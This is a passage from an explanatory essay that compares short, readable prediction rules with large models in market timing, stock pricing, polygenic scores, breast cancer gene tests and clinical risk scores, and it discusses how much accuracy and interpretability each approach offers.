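The sum is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with weights falling from 12/78 (15%) for the latest month to 1/78 (about 1%) for the oldest. The rule divides this average by $\hat\sigma_x^2$, the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year, so doubling the variance halves the position. The 0.05 only sets the overall scale and doesn't affect the Sharpe or information ratio. In words, the rule is to invest more when the market has risen recently and conditions are calm.

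### Testing the one-line rule

The table shows information ratios, with *t*-statistics in brackets. The last column shows what remains of the large model's performance after Nagel accounts for the one-line rule's returns as well as the market's.

| Data | Large model | One-line rule | Large model after accounting for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.255 (2.4) | 0.388 (3.7) | 0.100 (0.9) |
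| Artificial returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 (−1.8) | −0.432 (−4.1) | −0.066 (−0.6) |
| Artificial predictors | 0.228 (2.2) | 0.388 (3.7) | 0.086 (0.8) |

On the actual data, the rule did better than the model it imitates. The large model's *α* fell by about two thirds once Nagel accounted for the rule, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero (*t*-statistic 0.945), though a modest real advantage could produce the same figure. When Nagel instead accounted for the returns of a strategy based on the similarity formula, almost none of the *α* remained. The large model's ratio of 0.255 is lower than in the original paper because Nagel didn't divide returns by their recent volatility, a step that can create slight false predictability. With that step included, the result matches the original.

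For the second test, Nagel added random shocks to the market's returns so that gains tended to follow losses and losses to follow gains. A method that learned from the data should have stopped buying after gains, or at least stopped losing money by doing so. The large model kept putting positive weights on recent returns and lost money. Its loss is only borderline significant, but the formula explains the behaviour, because the 12 weights depend on the predictors, which had barely changed.

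The third test alters the predictors but not the returns. Nagel estimated how each predictor normally moves from one month to the next, then randomly flipped the signs of its unexpected monthly changes. The artificial predictors are as slow-moving as the real ones and are volatile at the same times, but they have lost most of the information about whether conditions were getting better or worse. With these predictors, the large model kept about nine tenths of its information ratio. Nagel acknowledges that the timing of the volatility might help predict returns, so the test doesn't remove every signal.

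A heavy ridge penalty produces an even simpler strategy. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that heavily penalized forecasts from a 12-month window have a 97.5% correlation with the plain average of the last 12 returns. The features hardly matter with a penalty this heavy. Elmore and Strauss conclude that adding complexity doesn't improve on standard ridge regression.

In this case, a readable rule accounts for most of what a 12,000-parameter model gained over holding the market. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Nagel designed it after the large model had done well on the same historical data. But he chose its form to resemble the model's weights and did not search for the most profitable rule.

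It is much less clear that anyone would have found the rule without the large model. Nagel found it by working out what that model was doing, and he notes that this kind of momentum isn't a well-known pattern in the overall market, perhaps because almost all the gains came before the 1970s. Choosing a few of the 15 predictors wouldn't have produced the rule either, because neither the weighted average of 12 returns nor the predictors' average variance is among them. An investor limited to short models could have done just as well by using the rule, but would probably not have known to try it.

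### The defence of large models

Kelly and his co-authors had anticipated part of this criticism. In a footnote, they credit Nagel, who was their journal's editor, with pointing out that slow-moving predictors and a short window could produce momentum. They found that their strategy still earned a significant *α* when compared with ordinary 12-month momentum. They also found that the fastest-changing predictors mattered most, above all the previous month's market return. Nagel's rule is a harder test than ordinary momentum because it also adjusts for volatility.

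Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. The largest market-timing model has a nominal complexity of 12,000, the number of its weights. But on one common measure, a ridgeless regression fitted to 12 months of returns has an effective complexity of only 12, because its forecasts can vary with those returns in only 12 independent ways. Counting parameters therefore exaggerates how freely the model can fit noise.

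Their reply also discusses implicit regularization, which keeps a model's weights small without an explicit penalty. Suppose one feature needs a weight of 1 to fit the data. If 100 features carry the same information, ridgeless regression gives each a weight of 0.01, and the sum of squared weights falls from 1 to 0.01. With far more features than months, the model can fit the returns with small weights in many ways, and its forecasts become steadier. This helps explain why performance recovers after the dip near 12 features.

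These points answer the objection that a model with 12,000 weights must be useless on new data, but they don't show that the market-timing profits came from relationships the model had learned. They also fit Nagel's account well, since a model with an effective complexity of 12 could easily behave like a weighted average of 12 returns.

Other critics question how the original paper measured performance. Jonathan Berk objects that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 strategies, each with its own random features. When Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts from the different draws before measuring performance, larger models no longer did better. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models creates an ensemble, which is in effect a complex model. That is a fair defence of complexity, and an ensemble of a thousand small models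 is no easier to read than one large model. With 12,000 features, different random draws give nearly the same forecasts, so Nagel's results don't depend on when the averaging is done.

Kelly and Malamud also tested artificial predictors that were as slow-moving as the real ones but had constant volatility. The large model failed on them, which might suggest that it had learned something from the real predictors. Nagel responds that constant volatility removes the strategy's signal for when to take smaller positions, so the model would also fail if his explanation were right.

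Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi argue that errors in measuring the predictors can limit the benefits of complexity. Hasan Fallahgoul derives limits on how much any method can learn from data and concludes that no method can learn complex relationships from such short windows. Nagel reaches a similar conclusion using the original paper's assumptions about noise. If returns depended on 12,000 features and the analyst knew all of them, 12 months of training would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.017. Even with no noise, the ratio would be only about 0.10, because 12 observations can reveal only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the true weights might lie. The large model appeared to add roughly 0.3.

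In *Virtue or Mirage?*, Kılıç (2025) applied the method to exchange rates and found that complexity brought only modest gains, and only in particular settings.

Nagel expects a complex model with suitable shrinkage to outperform one that leaves out relevant predictors, provided there is enough data to learn from. That agrees with Shen and Xiu's results on weak signals. He argues that the market-timing study doesn't demonstrate this advantage, but he doesn't conclude that short models are generally better.

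### Pricing thousands of stocks at once

Comparing individual stocks gives researchers much more data, because each month provides thousands of returns instead of one. In *APT or “AIPT”?*, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested large models on US stock data from 1963 to 2023. They began with 130 characteristics of each stock, such as company size and recent returns. A "factor" is a portfolio built from a characteristic by holding more of the stocks that score high on it and betting against those that score low.

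The team turned the 130 characteristics into as many as 360,000 random Fourier features and built a factor from each. Every month from 1993 on, they used the previous 360 months of data and a small ridge penalty to find the combination of factors with the best balance of return and risk, then recorded that combination's return the next month. To test whether fewer factors would be enough, they also compressed them into a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of factors that capture as much of their joint variation as possible.

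| Model | Number of factors or components | Sharpe ratio on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Fama–French model with momentum | 6 | 0.8 |
| Model by Hou and colleagues | 5 | 1.2 |
| Large model compressed to 5 components | 5 | About 1.3 |
| Large model compressed to 25 components | 25 | 2.9 |
| Large model | 360,000 | 3.7 |

Good summary features don't always make a short model accurate. The compressed versions tended to keep improving as the team added components that explained little of the variation. Five components should have been enough if a few common factors contained nearly all the useful information, as they do in the example of a thousand indicators. Even the five-component version would be unreadable, because each component mixes up to 360,000 random factors.

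The large model keeps its advantage with far fewer than 130 characteristics. The team also built 360,000 factors from only the five characteristics behind the Fama–French model (size, value, investment, profitability and momentum). The original model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.74, and the enlarged versions had between 1.93 and 2.50, depending on the penalty. Naming the five inputs is easy, but most of the improvement comes from curves and combinations of them, which are much harder to explain.

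More data also widened the gap in Sharpe ratio, from 0.8 to 2.5. With a 12-month window, the large model reached 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the best of five published models. The large model's ratio rose to 2.9, 3.3 and 3.7 with windows of 60, 120 and 360 months, while the best published model reached only 1.2 with the longest window. A short sample is enough to estimate a small model's few weights, so a longer one adds little.

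A Sharpe ratio of 3.7 is extremely high, and Didisheim and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on very small companies, whose shares are harder to trade. When they used only the largest fifth of companies, roughly 400 stocks, the ratio fell to about 1.6. That is still twice the ratio of the Fama–French model, which had the advantage of using stocks of all sizes.

Nagel's criticism applies to this study only in part. With a 12-month window, the closest match to a company today is likely to be the same company a month or two ago, so the large model may again amount to momentum. With 360 months, it can draw on decades of returns from other companies with similar characteristics. Nagel notes that the large stock-pricing model performs better with longer windows, whereas the market-timing model did best with the shortest one. Nagel takes this as a sign that the stock-pricing model is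 learning real patterns.

The stock-pricing study is therefore the better evidence that short models lose accuracy. It doesn't measure exactly how much they lose, because the team compared the large model with published models and compressed versions of itself, not with the best possible ten-factor model.

### Selecting thirty factors from 300,000

In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) looked for a better small model by selecting factors instead of compressing them. They used the same stock data and 130 characteristics, but with a 60-month training window and a slightly different formula for the random features. Their largest set had 300,000 candidate factors, or 5,000 for every month of training data.

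With so many candidates, countless combinations of factors fit the 60 training months perfectly. Ridgeless regression spreads the weight over nearly all the factors. Afsharhajari and Li used basis pursuit, which finds the combination with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is the limit of the lasso as its penalty shrinks towards zero. Basis pursuit always has a solution with no more nonzero weights than training months, so it could have kept 60 factors, but it kept only about 31 to 33, whether there were 30,000 candidates or 300,000.

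The sparse model had a higher Sharpe ratio than the dense one only with more than about 2,000 candidates per month, or 120,000 in total. As the number of candidates grew, the sparse model kept improving after the dense one had stopped. The paper plots these Sharpe ratios but doesn't give their values. For scale, the dense model of Didisheim and colleagues reached 2.9 with a 60-month window. The dense portfolio was slightly less volatile because it was more diversified, but the sparse one had higher average returns. With 300,000 candidates, the sparse portfolio earned more in nearly every month.

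Afsharhajari and Li conclude that complexity helps because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a few very good factors. Their theory explains how this could happen. The dense solution can use only combinations of factors spanned by the 60 training months, whereas the sparse solution can also use others. These other combinations raise returns only if they favour profitable factors. The theory assumes that they do, so support for this part of the explanation comes from the empirical results.

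The result is a narrow exception to the pattern that dense models do better on financial data. It comes from a single window length, and the dense model had almost no ridge penalty, although a well-chosen penalty often improves dense models. Didisheim and colleagues also got their best result, 3.7, from a dense model trained on six times as many months of data. It is not known whether the sparse model would keep its lead with that much data.

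It would be impossible to read the sparse model in any case. Thirty-two factors is already about three times as many as a person can take in, and each one starts from a formula like

$$\cos(\omega_1 z_1 + \omega_2 z_2 + \dots + \omega_{130} z_{130} + b)$$

where the *z*'s are a company's 130 characteristics and the other symbols stand for random numbers. Writing out 32 of these formulas takes 4,192 random numbers, before counting the weights that combine the factors. None of the factors has a name or an economic meaning that would let an investor say why the model favours a particular stock.

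The list of factors isn't stable either. Afsharhajari and Li averaged their results over 20 sets of random features, and no factor from one set appears in another. Within each set, the method chooses its factors again every month. The number of factors hardly changes, but an analyst has no fixed list of 32 to study and learn to interpret.

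## Genomics: how many variants a good prediction needs

Genetics also offers many candidate predictors, often a million or more. Unlike the random features in the stock-return models, each one has a fixed position in the genome that researchers can look up. Biobanks, which hold volunteers' DNA and health records, provide data on hundreds of thousands of people. A short list of named predictors should therefore have a better chance of predicting well here than in finance.

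### How a polygenic score adds up small effects

A genetic *variant* is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, usually by a single letter. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person can carry the less common letter zero, one or two times. A *polygenic score* gives each variant a weight and adds up:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\,\beta_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of copies of variant *j* that person *i* carries, and $\beta_j$ is the variant's weight. If three variants have weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 cm, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.4 cm. A score for height is calculated the same way, with thousands of terms.

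Heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, limits how accurate such a score can be. In *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression*, Qian, Tanigawa and colleagues (2020) cite estimates from twin and sibling studies that the heritability of height is 70% to 80%. Linear models of common variants explain only about 45% to 56% of the variation.

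Estimating the weights is hard because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium. If one variant makes people taller, its neighbours will seem to do so too, and a score that adds up their separate effects counts the same effect many times. Qian and colleagues raised R² for height by only 0.02 when they weighted 100,000 variants by their separate effects, but by 0.13 when they fitted 17,000 variants jointly.

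Sparse methods such as the lasso keep a few variants from each group of neighbouring ones and drop the rest, while dense methods spread small weights over the whole group. Many dense methods need only summary statistics, which are the results of testing each variant separately, and a table of correlations between variants. Biobanks can share summary statistics more easily than individual genomes.

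### Sparse and dense scores for four traits

In September 2026 Richland and colleagues published a comparison of both kinds of score, using 1,080,968 variants from 336,442 White British people in the UK Biobank. They trained the models on 70% of the people, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the other 20%. The models predicted height, body mass index (weight relative to height), asthma and coronary heart disease.

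The paper's method, uniLasso, first predicts the trait from each variant alone. Each person's prediction comes from a fit to everyone else. The method then runs a lasso on those predictions and allows only positive weights, so a variant must keep the direction of effect it has on its own. Variants with large separate effects have an advantage. A second version, uniLasso ES, takes the directions and penalties from FinnGen, a Finnish biobank with about 500,000 participants. The main dense method was PRS-CS, a Bayesian method that shrinks weights towards zero without setting any to exactly zero. The table shows accuracy on the test set, with the number of variants in brackets.

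| Method | Height, R² | Body mass index, R² | Asthma, AUC | Heart disease, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.713 (55,038) | 0.119 (33,076) | 0.619 (5,556) | 0.758 (2,615) |
| uniLasso | 0.707 (34,256) | 0.103 (18,833) | 0.620 (3,030) | 0.757 (1,009) |
| uniLasso ES | 0.716 (44,788) | 0.118 (24,598) | 0.623 (5,698) | 0.760 (1,310) |
| PRS-CS | 0.681 (750,510) | 0.129 (750,510) | 0.617 (750,510) | 0.766 (750,510) |

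The height figures make genetics look more predictive than it is, because every model also uses age, sex and ten measures of ancestry. Qian and colleagues, who studied nearly the same people, found that those twelve variables alone give an R² of 0.534. The variants add about 0.18 to that for the lasso, 0.17 for uniLasso and 0.15 for PRS-CS. UniLasso uses 38% fewer variants than the lasso, yet the gain from them is only about 3% smaller. The loss is larger for body mass index, where uniLasso uses 43% fewer variants and its R² is about an eighth lower than the lasso's.

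The methods used different data. The lasso and uniLasso learned from individual genomes in the UK Biobank. PRS-CS used only summary statistics and left out the rarer variants, but it also used data from FinnGen. When Richland and colleagues limited it to the UK Biobank, it no longer beat the lasso on any trait. Even with FinnGen, its lead of 0.010 for body mass index was small compared with the standard error of about 0.007, though the difference is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because all the methods were tested on the same people.

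Data and tuning can matter more than sparsity. In an earlier version of the paper, Richland and colleagues ran PRS-CS with default settings on UK Biobank data alone, and it scored 0.649 for height and 0.071 for body mass index. Tuning and adding the Finnish data nearly doubled the body mass index score. Qian and colleagues had reported 0.562 for height with the same method. A lasso score can therefore look much better or worse against dense scores depending on which of these results it is compared with.

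A fairer test gives sparse and dense methods the same individual genomes. Qian and colleagues came close, comparing the lasso with an approximation to ridge regression because exact ridge was too large to compute. For height, the lasso reached 0.713 with 45,653 variants, and the near-ridge model reached 0.699 with 175,012. SBayesR, a dense Bayesian method that works from summary statistics, reached 0.702 with 667,057. SBayesR was slightly ahead for asthma and high cholesterol, but the differences were within the margin of error.

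Ridge usually beat the lasso in the economic data because weak effects are hard to select when data are scarce. The genomic data cover about 270,000 people, enough to detect many small effects, and neighbouring variants carry overlapping information, so the lasso can drop about 95% of the variants without losing accuracy.

### Where sparse scores do well

Song, Zabad and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse polygenic risk score inference with the spike-and-slab LASSO*, tried to stop the lasso from shrinking large effects too much. Their method, SSLPRS, penalizes weights heavily if they are probably noise and lightly if they are probably real. On nine traits in the UK Biobank, it matched or beat the lasso when the researchers tuned its penalty. Its largest advantage over PRS-CS was 16%, for LDL ("bad") cholesterol, which suits the method because a few variants have large effects on it.

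Raben, Lello and colleagues (2023), in *Biobank-scale methods and projections for sparse polygenic prediction from machine learning*, compared the lasso with elastic nets, penalized logistic regression and PRS-CS on 11 traits. The lasso generally did as well as the best of them, and the amount of training data mattered more than the choice of method. They also tested the scores on siblings, who share much of their upbringing, by counting how often the sibling with a disease had a higher score than the one without it. PRS-CS routinely did worse here than the methods trained on individual genomes, even when its AUC was similar. One member of the team works at the company Genomic Prediction, but the lasso results agree with those of the Stanford group behind the two studies above.

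The number of variants in the best score varies widely between traits. Tanigawa, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Significant sparse polygenic risk scores across 813 traits in UK Biobank*, applied the lasso to 1,565 traits and found 813 scores that significantly improved on predictions from age, sex and ancestry. The score for iritis, an inflammation of the eye, uses a single variant, while the scores for coeliac disease and height use 428 and 51,209. Longer scores tended to add more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for measured quantities and 0.21 for yes-or-no traits. These correlations compare different traits, so they don't show how shortening a particular score would affect its accuracy.

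### More variants or better information about them

If near-duplicates add so little, using seven million variants instead of one million should hardly help. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction*, using a dense method called SBayesRC. They also gave it 96 annotations describing each variant's place in the genome and likely function. An annotation might record that a variant changes a protein or lies in a region that has stayed the same across many mammals. The table shows the average change in R² across 28 traits, relative to SBayesR with one million variants.

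| Variants | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 0% | +3.2% |
| 7 million | +2.8% | +14.2% |

These are relative gains, so an R² of 0.100 would rise to 0.114. If the two improvements simply multiplied, the combined gain would be about 6%, so more than half of the 14.2% comes from the interaction between them. Zheng and colleagues explain this by noting that neighbouring variants can stand in for one another. When a score leaves out the variant that affects a trait, a neighbour receives its weight, but the neighbour's annotation may describe something quite different. With seven million variants, the score is more likely to include the variant that affects the trait, and the annotation then helps the method distinguish it from its neighbours. Going up to ten million variants brought no further gain.

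An earlier method, LDpred-funct, shows the same dependence. *Incorporating functional priors improves polygenic prediction accuracy* (Márquez-Luna, Gazal and colleagues, 2021) used about six million variants and 75 annotations, and improved R² by 4.6% over SBayesR on average across 21 traits. With only the variants the biobank had measured directly, LDpred-funct did 6.9% worse than a method without annotations. Replacing the real annotations with random ones also removed the benefit, so the gain came from the biology the annotations describe rather than from having more annotation columns.

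This could explain why annotations barely improved Tanigawa and colleagues' predictions of height. They used annotations in a simple way, giving medically important variants a lighter lasso penalty, and R² rose from 0.176 to 0.177. Most of their million variants were directly measured, the setting in which annotations helped Márquez-Luna and colleagues least.

The 14% gain shows that a dense score can benefit from more variants and better information. It doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a score sparse, because Zheng and colleagues compared SBayesRC with other methods for summary statistics, not with a lasso trained on the same individual genomes. But when they used the annotations to pick the best million variants and fitted only those, the score was less accurate than one fitted to all seven million.

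Annotations also suggest a way to shorten the explanation without removing variants from the score. Regions that have stayed the same across 29 mammals cover 2.9% of the genome but contribute about 40% of the score's accuracy. If they also contain 2.9% of the seven million variants, the short phrase "variants in conserved regions" would stand for about 200,000 variants.

### What remains with 10, 100 or 1,000 variants

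Most of the sparse scores above contain far too many variants for a person to read. Cutting them to ten variants affects predictions of LDL cholesterol very differently from predictions of height.

Early studies of height had samples large enough to detect only the variants with the biggest effects, and these explained little of the variation. *Genome-wide association analysis identifies 20 loci that influence adult height* (Weedon et al., 2008) found 20 variants that together explained about 3%. *Hundreds of variants clustered in genomic loci and biological pathways affect human height* (Lango Allen et al., 2010) reached about 10% with 180 variants. A later study, *Defining the role of common variation in the genomic and biological architecture of adult human height* (Wood et al., 2014), reached about 29% with 9,500. *Genome-wide compound heterozygote analysis highlights alleles associated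 with adult height in Europeans* reports that 658 variants from that later study explained 19%.

*Common variants at 30 loci contribute to polygenic dyslipidemia* (Kathiresan et al., 2009) reports that 11 variants explained about 8% of the variation in LDL cholesterol. *Biological, clinical and population relevance of 95 loci for blood lipids* (Teslovich et al., 2010) reports about 12% for a few dozen variants. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* reports 16.7% for a score with 1,239,184 variants.

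| Trait | Variants in the score | Variation explained | Compared with the longest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 20 | 3% | 7% |
| Height | 180 | 10% | 24% |
| Height | 658 | 19% | 46% |
| Height | 9,500 | 29% | 70% |
| Height | 47,673 (Qian and colleagues) | 36% | 86% |
| Height | Millions (Márquez-Luna and colleagues) | 41% | 100% |
| LDL cholesterol | 11 | 8% | About half |
| LDL cholesterol | A few dozen | 12% | Almost three quarters |
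| LDL cholesterol | 1,239,184 | 16.7% | 100% |

The height figures leave out what age and sex predict, so they are lower than the R² values of about 0.7 above. The rows come from different groups of people, and the longer scores generally come from larger studies, which also estimate each weight better. The table therefore overstates how much length alone contributes, but not by enough to explain the difference between the traits. For LDL, about ten variants give half the accuracy of a million-variant score, and roughly a hundred give most of it. For height, twenty variants give less than a tenth of the possible accuracy, roughly a hundred give perhaps a fifth, and a thousand give only about half.

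Comparisons within a single dataset show the same pattern. Qian and colleagues found that the strongest single variant raised R² for height by only 0.002. The lasso's 47,673 variants raised it by 0.166, and a shorter model with 13,395 raised it by 0.139. Dropping more than 70% of the variants therefore lost about a sixth of the genetic contribution, while cutting to a single variant lost almost all of it.

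Short scores for LDL have been tried on patients whose high cholesterol has no single known cause. *A polygenic biomarker to identify patients with severe hypercholesterolemia of polygenic origin* started with 8,224 candidate variants and found that 36 gave the best fit in 2,197 Americans. According to *Polygenic Markers in Patients Diagnosed of Autosomal Dominant Hypercholesterolemia in Catalonia*, this score explained 30% more of the variation than an older one with 12 variants. Lipoprotein(a), another blood fat, is genetically simpler. Raben and colleagues found that every variant with a sizeable share of its score lies in or near one of three genes on chromosome 6.

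Limiting a score to ten variants therefore reduces accuracy only slightly for a trait like lipoprotein(a), but removes about half of it for LDL and nearly all of it for height. All three scores have the same form and often come from the same software, so the difference comes from how each trait's effects are spread across the genome. A doctor can avoid the loss by citing the whole polygenic score as one factor, such as "high genetic risk", much as a forecaster could cite the average of a thousand indicators.

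### Different lists with nearly the same accuracy

Equally accurate methods select very different lists of variants, so a given list may not identify the variants that matter. A list that did might be useful as an explanation, even if it were very long. Overlap in this table is the number of variants on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Trait | Lists compared | Overlap | Accuracy |
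|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Lasso and uniLasso | 27% | R² 0.713 and 0.707 |
| Height | Lasso and uniLasso ES | 20% | R² 0.713 and 0.716 |
| Asthma | Lasso and uniLasso | 36% | AUC 0.619 and 0.620 |
| Heart disease | Lasso and uniLasso ES | 7% | AUC 0.758 and 0.760 |
| LDL cholesterol | Lasso and boosting | 23% | Nearly equal |

The first four rows come from Richland and colleagues. For height, an overlap of 27% means that about 19,000 variants appear on both lists, out of about 70,000 that appear on at least one. Two random lists of the same lengths would share only about 1,700, so the methods agree more than they would by chance. The heart disease result is less striking than it looks, because age and sex probably account for much of the predictive accuracy, and the AUC would hardly change if some of the variants were useless.

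The list of variants depends on the training sample and the researchers' preferences as well as the method. When Richland and colleagues trained uniLasso on ten random selections of 75% of the people, the resulting lists overlapped by only 36% on average, even though any two selections shared about three quarters of their people. When Tanigawa and colleagues used the lighter penalty for medically important variants, the number of such variants in their height score rose from 2,129 to 4,187, while accuracy stayed practically the same. Rudin's group calls this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect.

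Some of the disagreement is harmless, because when two variants nearly always occur together, choosing one over the other changes the prediction little, and both point to the same stretch of DNA. The LDL comparison comes from *A statistical boosting framework for polygenic risk scores*, which describes a method that builds up a score in small steps. Its score used 7,163 variants and the lasso's used 8,924, with 3,030 in common. Both had large effects in the same regions, for example on chromosomes 2 and 19, and every variant with a comparatively large weight in the lasso score also appeared in the other one. Similarly, the 36-variant LDL score and a 33-variant extension of the older short score share only nine variants, from seven genes, but three more genes appear in both through different variants.

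The lists are therefore more trustworthy about regions with large effects than about individual variants with small ones. Most variants on the height list have small effects. *Estimation of non-null SNP effect size distributions* estimates that about 110,000 variants in the UK Biobank are associated with height. Raben and colleagues cite simulations of a trait with 50% heritability, in which the lasso begins to recover the relevant variants with about 30 people per relevant variant. At that rate, 110,000 variants would require 3.3 million people, about ten times as many as Richland and colleagues had. This is only a rough guide, since many of the 110,000 may be associated with height only because they are correlated with nearby variants. Raben and colleagues also warn that even enough data doesn't guarantee finding the variants that cause a trait.

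The sign of a variant's weight can also mislead readers. In the lasso score for height, 6,698 variants (12%) have a weight with the opposite sign from their effect when tested alone. A variant associated with being taller can lower the predicted height because the weights on neighbouring variants already account for that association. UniLasso rules out such reversals, which makes its list easier to read. But Richland and colleagues point out that the reversed sign is sometimes correct, and uniLasso may then pick another variant nearby instead.

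The list of variants that predicts best may also be a poor guide to causes. Song and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which variants had real effects. A heavy penalty gave a shorter list with fewer false entries. Tuning for accuracy usually led to a lighter penalty and a longer list, with more variants that had no real effect. When 1% of the variants had real effects, the tuned version predicted more reliably. Someone who wants to know which variants matter should therefore use a different list from someone who wants the best prediction.

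A list of weights is still a complete and exact description of a score, and anyone can use it to repeat the sum that produced a person's result. It is much weaker evidence about why the person is tall or ill. In the earlier version of their paper, Richland and colleagues suggested that sparse scores could concentrate weight on or near "truly causal variants", but in the published version they caution readers against interpreting the selected variants as causal.

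Scores also transfer poorly between populations, partly because correlations between neighbouring variants differ. Tanigawa and colleagues found that, for measured traits, their scores added about 56% as much accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry as for White British people, and 13% as much for people of African ancestry. The drop would probably be smaller if every score contained the variants that cause a trait, with the right weights.

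### Short gene lists in breast cancer

Doctors already use tests based on short gene lists to make decisions about breast cancer. These tests measure how active certain genes are in a tumour, whereas a polygenic score uses inherited variants. In *A multigene assay to predict recurrence of tamoxifen-treated, node-negative breast cancer*, Paik and colleagues (2004) combined 21 genes into a score for the risk that a cancer will return. Sixteen of the genes are related to cancer, and the other five provide a reference level.

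The score has since helped many women avoid chemotherapy. *Adjuvant chemotherapy guided by a 21-gene expression assay in breast cancer* (Sparano and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 6,711 women with middling scores to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. After nine years, 84.3% of those who had chemotherapy were alive without invasive cancer, compared with 83.3% of those who had not. But chemotherapy seemed to help some of the women aged 50 or younger.

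The genes on such a list do not necessarily drive the disease. *Most random gene expression signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published gene lists with random lists of the same length. Twenty-eight of the published lists did not predict outcomes significantly better than random ones, and 11 did worse than the typical random list. A list of genes from a study of laughter after meals had a statistically significant association with survival, as did over 90% of the random lists with more than 100 genes.

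Random gene lists are associated with survival because so many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing. Venet and his co-authors built a measure of cell division from genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of it. More than half of the genes in the breast cancer data were correlated with that measure. Adjusting for it removed almost all of the association between the gene lists and survival, for both published and random lists.

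The choice of genes still matters somewhat, since 19 of the 47 published lists beat random ones. A random list can also be significantly associated with outcomes without being accurate enough to guide treatment. But a short list can predict well because its genes all reflect the same process, just as the hundred measurements all reflected financial strain. For a patient who asks why her risk is high, "the tumour's cells are dividing quickly" may be a better explanation than the names of the genes.

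## Clinical prediction: when a short risk score keeps up

The 21-gene breast cancer test gives a doctor one number to act on, but a laboratory must first measure the genes. Many other clinical scores need only a few facts from a patient's notes and some addition. Hospitals now keep records detailed enough to train far larger models on the same patients, so researchers can check how much the short scores miss.

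### Adding up the points for one patient

Surgeons treat some failing hearts by implanting a pump called a left ventricular assist device. Mahesh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, built a score for the risk of dying within 90 days of the operation. They used the records of 20,914 patients, 2,221 of whom died in that time.

| Fact known before the operation | Points |
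|---|---|
| Aged 50 to 54 | 1 |
| Aged 55 to 66 | 2 |
| Aged 67 or older | 3 |
| Earlier heart surgery | 1 |
| Already on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body | 2 |
| Another heart operation planned at the same time | 1 |
| Support planned for the right side of the heart as well | 5 |

Take a 60-year-old who has had heart surgery before, is on the oxygenating machine and needs a valve repaired during the implant. The points are 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. A formula turns the total into a risk:

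$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score} - 9)/2.734}}$$

A score of 6 corresponds to a 25% risk of death. Each further point multiplies the odds of death by 1.44. If this patient also needed support for the right side of the heart, the score would rise to 11 and the risk to 67.5%.

The arithmetic is easy to check but coarse. A patient's estimated risk stays the same from age 55 to 66, then the 67th birthday adds a point, which would raise this patient's estimate from 25% to 32.5%. On patients held back for testing, the score had an AUC of 0.67. Mahesh and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.63 to 0.70 for existing heart-pump scores in other groups of patients. They didn't test a larger model on the same data, so the modest AUC may be due more to the registry's few variables than to the score's shortness.

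### How software chooses the items

Mahesh and colleagues built their score with FasterRisk, a program Rudin's group introduced in 2022 as a quicker alternative to RiskSLIM. The analyst sets the maximum number of items. FasterRisk then builds a list one item at a time, but keeps several promising lists at each step so one early choice can't rule out a better combination. It swaps single items in and out to find other lists that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies the weights by various factors before rounding them to whole numbers. Weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 would round to 0, 1 and 2, which drops the first item. Multiplied by 2.5, they round to 1, 2 and 5, which is much closer to the original proportions.

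AutoScore, the program that did well in the Boston emergency department, instead trains a random forest on all the candidate variables and ranks them by how much they help the forest predict. It then makes a points score from the top variable, another from the top two, and so on, and plots the accuracy of each on a separate group of patients. The analyst picks the number of variables at which the curve flattens. To set the points, AutoScore cuts measurements such as age into bands, fits a regression, divides the weights by the smallest one and rounds.

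### Logistic regression against machine learning

In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning on tabular clinical data. Machine learning had no advantage in AUC in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. In the other 137 its AUC was clearly higher, by about as much as the difference between 0.75 and 0.81, so weak testing may explain much of machine learning's good reputation at the time. The typical study considered 19 predictors, so most of the logistic models were fairly short, but the machine learning models generally had the same predictors. The review is therefore evidence that a simple formula is often enough, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using fewer predictors.

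Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, attribute such ties between simple and flexible models to the data. Tabular clinical data tend to have small samples, many errors and missing values, and a few predictors whose effects are close to linear. Flexible methods need larger samples. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events, such as deaths, per candidate predictor as logistic regression. They argue that hospitals would gain more from better data than from more complex models.

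### What a short list loses and what points lose

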